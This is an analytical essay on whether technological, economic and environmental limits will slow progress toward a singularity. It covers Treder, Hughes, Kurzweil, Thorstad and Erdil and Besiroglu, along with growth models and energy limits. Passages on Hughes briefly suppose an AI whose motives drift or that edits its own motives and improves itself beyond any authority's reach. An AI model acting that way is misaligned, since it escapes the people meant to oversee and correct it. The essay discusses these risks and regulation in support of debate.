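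### The quarrel with the singularitarians

*Singing the Singularity* appeared a few months before the fourth Singularity Summit, the New York conference where Kurzweil answered his critics. In it, Treder criticized "singularitarians", people who believe the singularity is possible and desirable. He thought the idea deserved serious discussion, but that its supporters were making such discussion harder.

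Treder first argued that people who insist a momentous event is possible without being able to prove it, or even call it inevitable, damage their credibility on everything else. He also thought it rash to call the singularity desirable when its own supporters admitted they didn't know what it would be like.

Treder was harsher about technocracy, or rule by experts. Some singularitarians said that they alone knew how to make the event "friendly", by building a superhuman AI that would be safe for people. Treder thought this sounded "childishly naive". It implied that a few very clever people should make the world's big decisions, and that voters and regulators would only get in the way. He also doubted that anyone could keep control, because people have used fire to kill as well as to cook, and nearly every important technology since has been both useful and dangerous.

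Treder was also concerned about complacency. He compared singularitarians with Christian millenarians, who expect Christ to return and put the world right. If people believe a superintelligence will soon end poverty, war and pollution, they have little reason to work on those problems today.

The replies were sharp. One commenter objected that the phrase "possible and desirable" came from a declaration that Eliezer Yudkowsky had written ten years earlier, as a teenager, and no longer agreed with. The commenter said that Yudkowsky's supporters at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence did not assume that the outcome would be good. Treder was accusing the same people of believing both that the singularity was bound to be good and that it could be good if someone managed it carefully.

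This is a fair criticism of the essay, since people work on AI safety because they think AI might be unsafe. Treder had also quoted evidence against his own argument, including the Summit organisers' statement that some people regard the singularity as dangerous and Kurzweil's description of it as neither utopian nor dystopian.

Michael Anissimov, who worked at the Singularity Institute, answered at length on his own blog and more briefly in the comments. He wrote that people seriously committed to the idea held a more nuanced view than Kurzweil's, and that most of the institute's supporters did not oppose regulation. He gave the example of Carl Shulman, an intern there, who had just given a conference talk on arms control and intelligence explosions. He also said the fear of an AI improving itself out of control rested on technical arguments, such as those in Steve Omohundro's paper *Basic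 AI Drives*, and that critics should answer those arguments instead of looking for political motives behind them. Giulio Prisco of the IEET agreed that Treder had relied on outdated material, but found Anissimov's reply "too defensive".

Hughes took Treder's side. He estimated that 10,000 times as many people had learned about the singularity from Kurzweil as from the Singularity Institute's discussions. He therefore compared the complaint that Treder had ignored the institute's more sophisticated views to a Rosicrucian (a member of a small mystical order) complaining that Richard Dawkins had left the order out of his attack on Christianity. The 10,000 figure is obviously a guess, but Hughes was right that the popular version of an idea is a legitimate target.

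Kurzweil soon supplied some evidence for the charge of complacency. The New Atlantis reported that he opened his talk at the October Summit by saying that if everything was "going to hell in a handbasket", the exponentially growing technologies of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "will save us". A year later, Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010) described Anissimov's long rebuke to transhumanists who were waiting for technology to solve all of humanity's problems. By that point, at least, Anissimov and Treder agreed about complacency. Treder's mistake was to treat Kurzweil's hopeful readers and the worried researchers at the Singularity Institute as one group.

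Much of the thread was about who had been invited to speak at the Summit. Athena Andreadis, a commenter, noted that all seven of the Singularity Institute's directors were men, as were seven of its eight advisers. She added that the IEET's own five directors were all men too. Anissimov replied that a third of the Singularity Institute's paid staff were women and that few women worked on artificial general intelligence (AI able to handle any intellectual task) or on decision theory. Another commenter answered that several of the invited men didn't work in those fields either. The exchange shows how narrow a group was discussing a change that, by its own account, would affect everyone, but it doesn't prove that the Singularity Institute wanted to bypass democracy.

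One reader found Treder's essay entirely sensible but asked whether common sense should be applied to an event that would transform the basis of common sense. This objection is a version of Vinge's prediction horizon, and it counts equally against anyone who says that the singularity will be wonderful. Common sense can still be used to criticize forecasts about the years before the event, when ordinary budgets, laws and elections will still apply.

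### Changing the speed or changing the direction

*Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* (September 2009) is the closest Treder came to a theory of what limits technology. In it he wrote that people argue over how AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology should be regulated, funded and used, and that companies and governments shape these technologies through endless discussions. None of the three essays sorts the obstacles into economic, environmental, ethical and political limits. Treder also wrote that politics shapes technology, which is different from slowing it down, since government funding can speed up a field.

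The essay began with an embarrassment for Treder, who had announced that only 6% of people answering an IEET poll agreed that a singularity was "certain to occur before the middle of this century". A reader then pointed out that he might have misread the results, because the percentages compared the poll's statements with one another and did not show how many people agreed with each. Treder apologised. Even a correct figure would have meant little, since someone who thought a singularity 90% likely would also have disagreed that it was certain.

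He also wrote that the IEET should promote principles to help guide whatever technologies came along, and that predicting particular technologies was not its job. This position is stronger than the one he took in *Why Slow Matters* the following June, because it doesn't depend on progress being slow.

Cascio held that position more consistently. On 3 October 2009, the day the Summit opened, he was due to speak elsewhere in New York, and Treder quoted the announcement of his talk. Cascio complained that leading supporters of the singularity described the future in language "devoid of politics and culture", the two things most likely to decide the direction of an intelligence explosion, and he called this omission potentially dangerous. His argument doesn't depend on the explosion's speed. If Kurzweil's singularity arrived when he predicted, Treder's forecast would be wrong, but Cascio's question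 about who held power over it would become more pressing.

Hughes (2007) went further and called for new limits. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at an earlier Singularity Summit, he said that machine minds more intelligent than people were very likely within fifty years and probably very dangerous. He had no calculation to support this and admitted that he had believed it since he was twelve. He thought the project to build friendly AI was worthwhile but insufficient, because a machine's motives could drift or the machine could edit them.

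He noticed an inconsistency in the singularitarians he met, who agreed that the singularity might be a catastrophe but still wanted to go "full speed ahead". Hughes compared this with nuclear war, which is reasonable to worry about if the worry leads to arms control and diplomacy. He wanted the same kind of response to AI.

Hughes's example of the danger was the Storm Worm, a malicious program already in the news. It had taken over as many as two million computers, and when security researchers tried to examine it, the infected machines flooded the researchers' computers with traffic. The program was nowhere near human intelligence, but Hughes argued that software with the intelligence of a cockroach can do a lot of damage, and that governments needed systems to detect and stop it.

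He proposed licences for the most powerful abilities, like driving licences. He argued that if only governments may own nuclear weapons, then perhaps only governments should own AI above a certain level, and that some technologies might need a ban. He cited as a precedent the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which 40 countries agreed to restrict trade in goods including supercomputers and encryption software. He doubted the singularitarian view that it was "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity".

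Hughes acknowledged that the international force in his plan would probably need powerful AI itself to police dangerous AI, and might control it about as well as a soldier controls an elephant on a battlefield. Singularitarians also objected that a machine might improve itself too quickly for any authority to react. Hughes replied that in that case people had to discuss how to prevent it. His reply is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that any of his measures would work.

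Treder argued for political engagement because he thought the great technologies were a long way off, while Hughes argued for it because he thought they were coming and could kill people. Two leading figures at the institute made similar demands based on quite different forecasts, which is further evidence that the demands don't depend on Treder's forecast.

The British futurist David Wood rejected Treder's kind of forecast outright. The IEET published his essay in July 2015, the month in which Transpolitica (2015) announced that the institute was reprinting chapters from its book *Envisioning Politics 2.0*. There Wood (2015), in *Four political futures*, sorted responses to technology into four camps:

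| Position | View of the pace of change | What its supporters want from politics |
|---|---|---|
| Technosceptical | It will slow down by itself | Nothing special |
| Technoconservative | It is too fast and dangerous | A brake on technology |
| Technolibertarian | Faster is better | As little interference as possible |
| Technoprogressive | It will probably stay fast | Regulation and fair access |

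Wood is a technoprogressive. He thinks progress is very unlikely to stall, because advances lead to further advances and researchers quickly adopt tools from other fields. For example, nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science increasingly draw on one another. This is close to Kurzweil's argument and has the same weakness, which is that later advances may be harder to make.

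Treder doesn't fit anywhere in Wood's table. He agrees with the technosceptics, as Wood describes them, about the speed of change, but not with their conclusion that there is no need to worry. His politics are technoprogressive, and he thinks there is a great deal to do. His essays are a counterexample to the assumption in Wood's scheme that people who expect little change will want little action.

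Wood moved towards Treder on two points. He accepted that public mood, legislation and political decisions can change the timing of particular breakthroughs. He also accepted that progress could stop, and the one way he saw this happening was the collapse of society into a new dark age, perhaps through climate change or a pandemic that air travellers spread around the world. Treder expected mounting problems to hold technology back gradually, whereas Wood worried mainly about a single disaster large enough to end progress. He warned technologists that if they ignored such threats, they could miss out on the longer lives and better minds they hoped for.

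Wood didn't believe that people could choose to stop technology as a whole. Every country and company would have to agree and trust the others to comply, but too many powerful people benefit from new products. He compared a halt to switching off the internet, which would end online fraud and abuse but also shut down banking, shopping and much of healthcare. His argument against a general halt is convincing, but it applies less to Hughes's proposals, which would restrict only particular technologies.

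Wood disagrees with the technolibertarians about who will benefit from new technology. They expect falling prices to solve the problem of inequality, and he grants that this sometimes happens, as with smartphones, which 18% of Americans had in 2009 and 64% had in 2014. But he doubts that treatments to slow ageing or improve the brain would spread in the same way, because a company may earn more by selling an expensive product to a few rich customers. Marijn Dekkers, the head of the drug company Bayer, had said that it developed one medicine "for western patients who can afford it". If the most important inventions reach the market on Kurzweil's schedule but stay expensive, most people's lives will change much later than the technology does.

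## The economic case for slower progress

Four economic mechanisms could slow progress. People take a long time to adopt new technology, good ideas become harder to find, the slowest step in a process holds up the rest, and automation could leave customers without wages to spend. Slow adoption mainly affects what technology does for people, while the other three could slow invention itself.

### Adoption takes time

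The transhumanist philosopher Max More thought Ray Kurzweil had overlooked the work of fitting a new technology into people's lives and jobs. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil (2002) agreed about where technology was heading but not about how smoothly it would advance. More expected a "surge", in which progress would keep accelerating and transform human life within a historically short time, but in stages and for some people before others. His best guess was the middle of the century, within a range from 2020 to 2100.

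More's main evidence was business computing. Companies used computers for decades before any effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s, and he attributed the delay to the time they took to reorganise. He had seen the same struggle while advising businesses on change. Firms bought good customer-management software, but many of the projects failed because nobody had redesigned the work or the staff's incentives. He suggested that Kurzweil's double exponential might describe the invention of new technologies very well, "but not necessarily their full implementation and effects".

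Kurzweil replied that adoption was speeding up too, and charted how long various inventions had taken to reach a quarter of the US population. He added that firms that cannot change lose out to those that can. He also wrote that although some people still plough with oxen, this has not slowed Intel's chip designers.

The point about oxen is true but doesn't answer More's argument. Intel doesn't need those farmers as customers, but it needs the companies in More's example, whose purchases help pay for the next generation of chips. The chart also covers an easier kind of adoption, since a household can adopt the telephone just by getting one, while a company has to change people's jobs to adopt a new technology.

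More also argued that slow-moving technologies hold back fast ones, and gave programming tools as an example. Kurzweil disagreed, but his own figures support More's argument. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years and the price-performance of processors every year. At those rates, over 25 years productivity would increase by a factor of 18 and price-performance by a factor of more than 33 million.

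Still, More was describing a delay. If firms always take twenty years to absorb an invention, its effects follow the same curve as the technology, but twenty years later. He thought friction might cause a delay of two years or twenty, and expected it to fade near the end, when people could modify their own minds. Kurzweil remarked that their dates for the singularity were perhaps only five years apart.

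The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports his estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and equipment) by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He thinks the true figure will be lower, because AI has trouble learning tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. But this kind of estimate goes out of date quickly, because it depends on which tasks AI can do profitably, and AI keeps learning new ones.

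### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, tested whether research itself was becoming less productive. They started from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Each researcher's contribution to chip progress is the yearly percentage improvement in chips divided by the number of researchers working on them. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers from firms' spending on research and development (R&D).

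Chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold. By 2014, each researcher was therefore contributing one-eighteenth as much to that growth as in 1971, a fall of about 7% a year. Yields of major US crops also grew steadily, by 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity now grows more slowly.

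These results can be used to estimate the exponent a in the growth equation dW/dt = k·W^a, which Kurzweil's model sets to 1. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the period while research productivity fell eighteenfold. If the number of researchers is fixed and none duplicate each other's work, those figures give an a of about 0.8. With that exponent and only the researchers of 1971, density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, and it would have taken roughly 250 years to reach the level it actually reached in 43.

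The exponent is much lower for the economy as a whole. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a figure from Bloom and colleagues' work that implies an a of about −2. The gap is partly due to the choice of unit, since chip density doubles every two years, whereas the productivity of a whole economy takes decades to double.

Kurzweil had once considered the opposite possibility. He told More that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the point about improvements multiplying one another to argue that computing power might rise exponentially with knowledge. On that assumption, computing power in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec then conceded that a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. The two men settled on growth faster than Kurzweil's original exponential, but they had no data on research effort. Bloom and colleagues' data suggest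 that growth would be slower than exponential unless the number of researchers kept rising.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the best reply, drawing on a 2025 study by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. The average US firm produced about 50% more patents per dollar of R&D than in 1977, although the data were too variable to rule out no change. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar, defined as patents that differed from earlier ones but resembled later ones. Yet the stock market valued the average patent less. Asterisk concludes that people still have good ideas but that markets have become worse at rewarding them, because less productive firms keep their customers. That would make the slowdown a problem of adoption, like the one More describes.

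This argument works better against the figure for the whole economy than against the one for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured chip density directly and the industry had plenty of buyers for denser chips. The two sets of findings are also compatible. If each patent adds a fixed amount to technology, a steady number of patents per researcher still means a falling percentage growth rate, because the total keeps growing.

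A different reply comes from Ord's model, in which AI adds to the research workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attaches two conditions to this reply. First, AI has to keep getting cheaper to run. Otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and in this model a fixed population cannot sustain exponential growth. Second, the share of research tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough, or people become the bottleneck.

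### The slowest step sets the pace

The economist William Baumol observed that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, however productive factories become. As other things get cheaper, activities like this make up a growing share of total costs. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) applied his idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggesting that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

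Suppose a drug company's project takes 100 days, with 90 days of computer modelling and paperwork and 10 days of laboratory tests. AI speeds up the first part but not the tests:

| Speed-up of the 90 days | Length of the whole project | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 days | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| Instantaneous | 10 days | 10 times |

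Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster, and would save less than a day compared with a hundredfold speed-up. The limit depends on the total time taken by the steps that AI does not speed up, not on the number of steps. If the tests had taken 50 of the 100 days, the project could have been at most twice as fast.

The limit rises if AI can also do some of the tests. Automating half the laboratory time doubles the maximum gain to twentyfold, and automating nine-tenths of it raises the maximum to a hundredfold. Each further day of work that AI takes over therefore raises the maximum by more than the one before, and this limit disappears if AI takes over all of the laboratory work.

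The company could also reassign people. Suppose a different person handles each of the 100 days of work. The 90 who lose their tasks retrain and join the 10 in the laboratory, so ten people now share each day of testing. If ten people can finish a day's tests in a tenth of a day, the project takes one day, a hundred times faster than before. But extra people can't shorten the wait if the tests involve waiting for cells to grow.

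Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, have a general formula for these cases. Suppose machines do most tasks at negligible cost and people do the remaining share, f. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, nothing can, as with car bodies and engines. The table shows how much output rises:

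| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 6 times | 16 times | 102 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 18 times | 100 times | 2,150 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 316 times | 10,000 times | 4.6 million times |

Automating 90% of tasks yields at least a tenfold gain if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87, which would make the gain far larger. However, those estimates measure how easily US firms can replace labour with equipment, not whether computer modelling can replace a laboratory test.

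Two recent papers propose bottlenecks that might last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes human checking of AI's work. If AI does 99% of a job and people have to oversee the remaining 1%, that 1% limits how fast the whole job can be done, though in the drug company's case it would still allow a hundredfold speed-up. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proposes physical work, which machines often find hard even when people find it easy. It shows that human labour would still be needed even with unlimited computing power if machines could never do some essential physical task at any price. But the paper assumes that such a task exists, which is the point in dispute.

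### Who would buy the output

The American software developer Martin Ford thought that automation could cut off the consumer spending that funds it. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), he pictured the mass market as a tunnel full of moving lights, where each light is a person and its brightness is that person's spending power. A firm that replaces its staff with machines cuts its costs and dims only a few lights. If every firm does this, the tunnel goes dark and they all lose their customers.

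Ford expected mass unemployment to come before a singularity, because machines that can do routine jobs need less advanced technology. Falling sales would then remove the incentive to pay for the technology a singularity requires. Kurzweil's model produces a ceiling only when spending on computing shrinks, which is in effect what Ford was predicting.

The standard reply is that the wages a firm saves go to its owners as profit or to its customers through lower prices. Suppose a country has an annual income of $100 billion, with $60 billion in wages and $40 billion in profit. Workers spend 95% of their income on consumer goods and owners spend 60%, so consumer spending is $81 billion. If automation shifts half the wages to profit, consumer spending falls by 13%, to $70.5 billion. Total demand stays the same only if someone invests the extra $10.5 billion that people now save.

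Economists and Ford disagree about whether anyone would buy the products. Erdil and Besiroglu say that a shift of income towards people who save more could speed up growth, because savings pay for more machines. But their model assumes that all savings become investment, so demand can never fall short and the model cannot be used to test Ford's claim. Ford reasonably asks why firms would build more capacity when fewer people can afford the products, though owners, governments and other firms would still be buying.

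Governments could also prevent the collapse by taxing profits and paying people an income, which is roughly what Ford recommended. Ford's limit is therefore partly political.

Ford's argument also conflicts with the one about bottlenecks. If people remain essential for the last tenth of the work, their labour becomes more valuable as machines take over the rest. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds conditions in which automation stays partial and wages rise without limit. Under those conditions, Ford's problem would arise only if most displaced workers couldn't do the remaining jobs.

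### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, combines several of these arguments. He is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, and his target is Good's intelligence explosion. He is prepared to grant that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that it would then keep growing fast enough, for five reasons:

- Sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.
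- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck is enough to slow the process.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat that chips give off.
- Intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easy fish first. His most striking example is medicine, where each billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline because the difficulty lies in the problem, regardless of who works on it.

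He then examines two philosophers' arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers argued that a small increase in a designer's ability can produce a large improvement in the design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have done what he did.

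Nick Bostrom's argument is more mathematical. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of good design work that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is the amount of work each extra unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom supposed that a self-improving system does design work in proportion to its intelligence, I, while recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to I², which is hyperbolic growth. He based the fall in recalcitrance on Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had kept computers doubling in capacity every 18 months.

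Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because Bloom and colleagues found that it rose eighteenfold, and he concludes that recalcitrance was increasing. He is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement. Engineers added about three million times as much density to chips in 2014 as in 1971, with eighteen times the effort, so the effort per unit of density fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If intelligence rose in step with chip density, the corrected figures would lower the exponent in Bostrom's model only from 2 to about 1.8, and growth would still be hyperbolic.

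Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends heavily on his fifth reason, that intelligence does not improve as fast as hardware. As evidence, he points out that the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

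But growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. When a chess player's rating rises steadily, for example, the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. One candidate is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluation group METR reported in 2025 had been doubling about every seven months. Whether this measures intelligence is debatable, but it is much closer to useful work than a count of transistors.

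His argument about bottlenecks is also too strong. When AI developers run short of training data, they can use more computing power to generate some, or look for methods that need less data. Such substitutes usually reduce how much a shortage of one input slows progress.

Thorstad mainly argues that the burden of proof lies with those who expect an intelligence explosion, and that they have not given good enough reasons to expect one. He does not claim that an explosion is impossible. His argument is a reasonable reply to Bostrom, who thought a transition taking somewhere between minutes and years was highly likely. It is weaker against Kurzweil. Thorstad points out that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion, but that pace would be more than enough for Kurzweil's timetable.

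### Why automation might still produce explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, and reviewed three arguments for it and nine against.

The first argument for explosive growth allows for ideas getting harder to find. It uses an estimate, drawn from Bloom and colleagues, that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. This effect is normally modest because a country cannot double its workforce at will, but it could if AI can do the work. Doubling the machines and AI workers would double output directly, and the extra research would raise productivity by another 25%, so output would rise to 2.5 times its previous level. The economy could then afford the next doubling sooner, and growth would accelerate. Growth would still accelerate if doubling the inputs directly multiplied output by less than 2,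 as long as it multiplied it by more than about 1.6.

The second argument does not depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that a computer able to match the human brain would cost about $15,000. If such a machine could replace an average US worker, an economy that invested 20% of its income would grow explosively just by building more of them. But if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, the machine costs $150,000 and explosive growth becomes unlikely at the hardware prices of the time. Those prices were halving every two and a half years, though, so a tenfold error would delay explosive growth by about eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

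Their third argument concerns the one-off gain from partial automation, shown in the table above. Even a large gain produces explosive growth only if it comes quickly. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, it would grow about 12% a year, which is well below their threshold but still around six times the usual US rate.

Sceptics often point out that electricity, cars and computers did not speed up growth in rich countries. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of these removed the need for more workers, the one major input that investment cannot simply multiply, whereas human-level AI would. This is their best answer, but it applies only to AI that can replace people in nearly all work.

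Erdil and Besiroglu judged each of five objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI, and statistics that miss the change. They thought the other four very unlikely to do so, including the objection that people will insist on buying from other people. Yet overall, they thought explosive growth this century was only about as likely as not, given AI that can do almost all work. Five independent obstacles, each with a 15% chance of stopping explosive growth, would together have a 56% chance of stopping it. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the obstacles are not independent, which lowers the combined risk. For example, AI that was good at getting round one bottleneck would probably be good at getting round others.

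Later work has concentrated on how quickly the last human tasks will disappear. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) found that machines in the US economy had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Automation helps growth mainly by moving work from people to these faster-improving machines, but the tasks that remain are "weak links" that limit growth. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones accepts that AI could well accelerate growth, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. He points out that someone with a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive.

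Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones about how wide a range of tasks AI will be able to do. According to the post, Jones assumes that machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, as in the past century, and that σ is 0.2. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, those numbers give growth of about 2.6% a year from automation. For growth to reach 30% a year, the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by about 19% a year.

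Growth also depends on how the share of tasks left to humans declines. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, some human tasks always remain. Erdil and Besiroglu consider machines taking over a fixed 1% of the original tasks each year instead. With σ at 0.5, growth is about 4% a year when half the tasks remain, and passes 30% when about 8% remain. A century of data supports Jones, but each machine in that period did a narrow range of jobs. A general-purpose AI might take over many of the remaining tasks at once.

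In other models from 2026, the result also depends on the speed of automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become hyperbolic despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* predicts explosive growth in the long run, but finds that machines take a long time to reach almost all tasks. Before then, a small core of fully automated industries may grow faster than the rest of the economy by producing data for one another.

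The share of tasks left to people would take 114 years to fall from 50% to 5% at Jones's rate of 2% a year, but 11 years at 19% a year.

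## The environmental case: energy, materials and climate

Machines that take over human work need electricity and metals, and they give off heat. People who think the environment will slow technology make three different arguments, often without separating them. The first is that a resource will run out, the second is that waste will damage the climate, soil and water on which the economy depends, and the third is that supply will grow too slowly, even where the resource is plentiful. For example, a town beside a full reservoir can still be short of water while it waits for pipes. Depletion and damage could limit how far technology advances, whereas slow supply usually causes a delay.

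### The Limits to Growth

The best-known argument for a ceiling on growth is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. Their team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3, a computer model that calculated how population, food production, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources affected one another.

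In most runs, growth continued into the twenty-first century and then reversed, with a collapse before 2100. Delays caused the collapse. Pollution takes years to do harm, and a population keeps growing for decades after families get smaller, so the world overshoots the level it can sustain before anyone feels the limit. The physicist Tom Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, recalls that growth still reversed even when the team doubled the assumed resources and added better efficiency, aggressive recycling and strict pollution controls. To prevent a collapse, they had to cap industrial output and match births to deaths from 1975.

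Kümmel (2024), in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, dates the collapse in the business-as-usual run to around 2030. He attributes it to the laws of thermodynamics, under which nothing happens without converting energy and creating disorder. Those laws do limit growth in energy use, but they don't imply that the world economy will be near that limit around 2030.

The book also explained why dividing reserves by current use gives a misleading answer when use is growing. If reserves would last s years at today's rate, and use grows at a rate r, they actually last

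ln(r·s + 1)/r years

In 1972 the world had 775 million tonnes of known chromium reserves and mined 1.85 million tonnes a year. At that rate the reserves would last about 420 years. With use growing at 2.6% a year, they would last only 95 years, and reserves five times as large would last 154.

For oil, the same method gave 20 years, or 50 years with five times the known reserves. Those periods ended in 1992 and 2022, and the oil did not run out. The book's defenders point out that it never offered these figures as forecasts, and that World3 used a single generic resource instead. Still, it is a mistake to treat reserves as a fixed stock. They are the deposits that companies have found and can extract at a profit, so they grow when prices rise or methods improve. The economist Julian Simon added that people switch materials. Shipbuilders, for example, worried about timber supplies from the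 sixteenth century onwards and later began to build in iron and steel.

Allen Kneese, an economist who testified to the US Congress in 1973, complained that World3 had population, capital and pollution growing exponentially while technology improved only in steps. Kurzweil assumes that technology improves exponentially. Much of the disagreement between World3 and Kurzweil's model therefore comes from their starting assumptions about technology.

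Murphy reports that later comparisons with real data show no significant departure from the runs that end in collapse, and rule out the report's best case, in which the world settles into a stable balance. This supports a forecast of collapse less than it seems to, because growth in the collapsing runs continues for decades before it reverses, so the data up to now would look much the same if growth were going to last another century. The comparisons do rebut the claim that history has already refuted the report, and Murphy claims only that it is too early to call the results invalid.

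### What happened to peak oil

When Treder listed peak oil among the world's coming troubles in 2010, the world produced roughly 88 million barrels a day of oil and similar liquid fuels. By 2019 it produced about 100 million. Output fell in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand, but had passed its old record by 2023. American crude production more than doubled between 2010 and 2023, from about 5.5 million barrels a day to about 13 million, because companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock.

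The people who predicted a peak in oil production were partly right, because output of crude from conventional wells has barely grown since the mid-2000s. But oil at around $100 a barrel made shale worth drilling, much as Simon would have expected.

In *The Already-Written Future?*, Murphy argues that past success may be "a decent short-term model" but cannot guarantee anything indefinitely on a finite planet. That is a fair reply to Kurzweil's remark about chip materials, "we find the materials", if Kurzweil meant that we always will. But the singularity thesis needs materials to last only a few decades, and a decent short-term model is quite useful over that period.

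### Climate change

Shale oil postponed the depletion problem but made the waste problem worse, since burning more oil releases more carbon dioxide. Climate change could slow technological progress by making people poorer, or by diverting money to repairs and flood defences.

Moderate climate damage would not delay Kurzweil's timetable by much. If it permanently cut spending on computing by a tenth, the 19 years from 2026 to 2045 would become about 21 in his model. A delay long enough to refute his thesis would require something closer to the social collapse that David Wood feared. The model favors Kurzweil's thesis, but the economic effect of a warmer climate on progress in computing is fairly indirect on any account.

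Computing is also a small part of the climate problem. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, takes that projection from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* earlier projected data-centre emissions of around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the emissions from the world's electricity. Governments could still restrict data centres on climate grounds, but that would be a political limit, which data centres running on solar or nuclear power could avoid.

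### Murphy's calculation

Murphy also looked for a ceiling that no new fuel could remove. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or from nuclear fusion, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. If energy use grows, the planet has to become hotter until it radiates as much as it receives:

F(1 − α)·πR² + P = 4πR²·σT⁴

F is the strength of sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and α is the share of it that the Earth reflects, 29%. R is the Earth's radius, P is the power people use, and T is the temperature, to which Murphy adds 33 degrees for the greenhouse effect. σ is a physical constant that links temperature to radiated heat.

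People use about 18 trillion watts (18 terawatts, or TW) of power. Murphy's figures imply that the Earth absorbs about 122,600 TW of sunlight, and *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives about 120,000 TW. Human energy use would have to grow about 6,700-fold to match that. This would take about 390 years at 2.3% growth a year, which is close to the average of the past century, or about 13 years if energy use doubled every year.

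| Human energy use | Warming from waste heat alone | Time at 2.3% a year | Time if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 TW (now) | 0.01°C | 0 | 0 |
| 180 TW | 0.1°C | 101 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,800 TW | 0.9°C | 203 years | 6.6 years |
| 18,000 TW | 9°C | 304 years | 10 years |
| 120,000 TW | 47°C | 387 years | 12.7 years |

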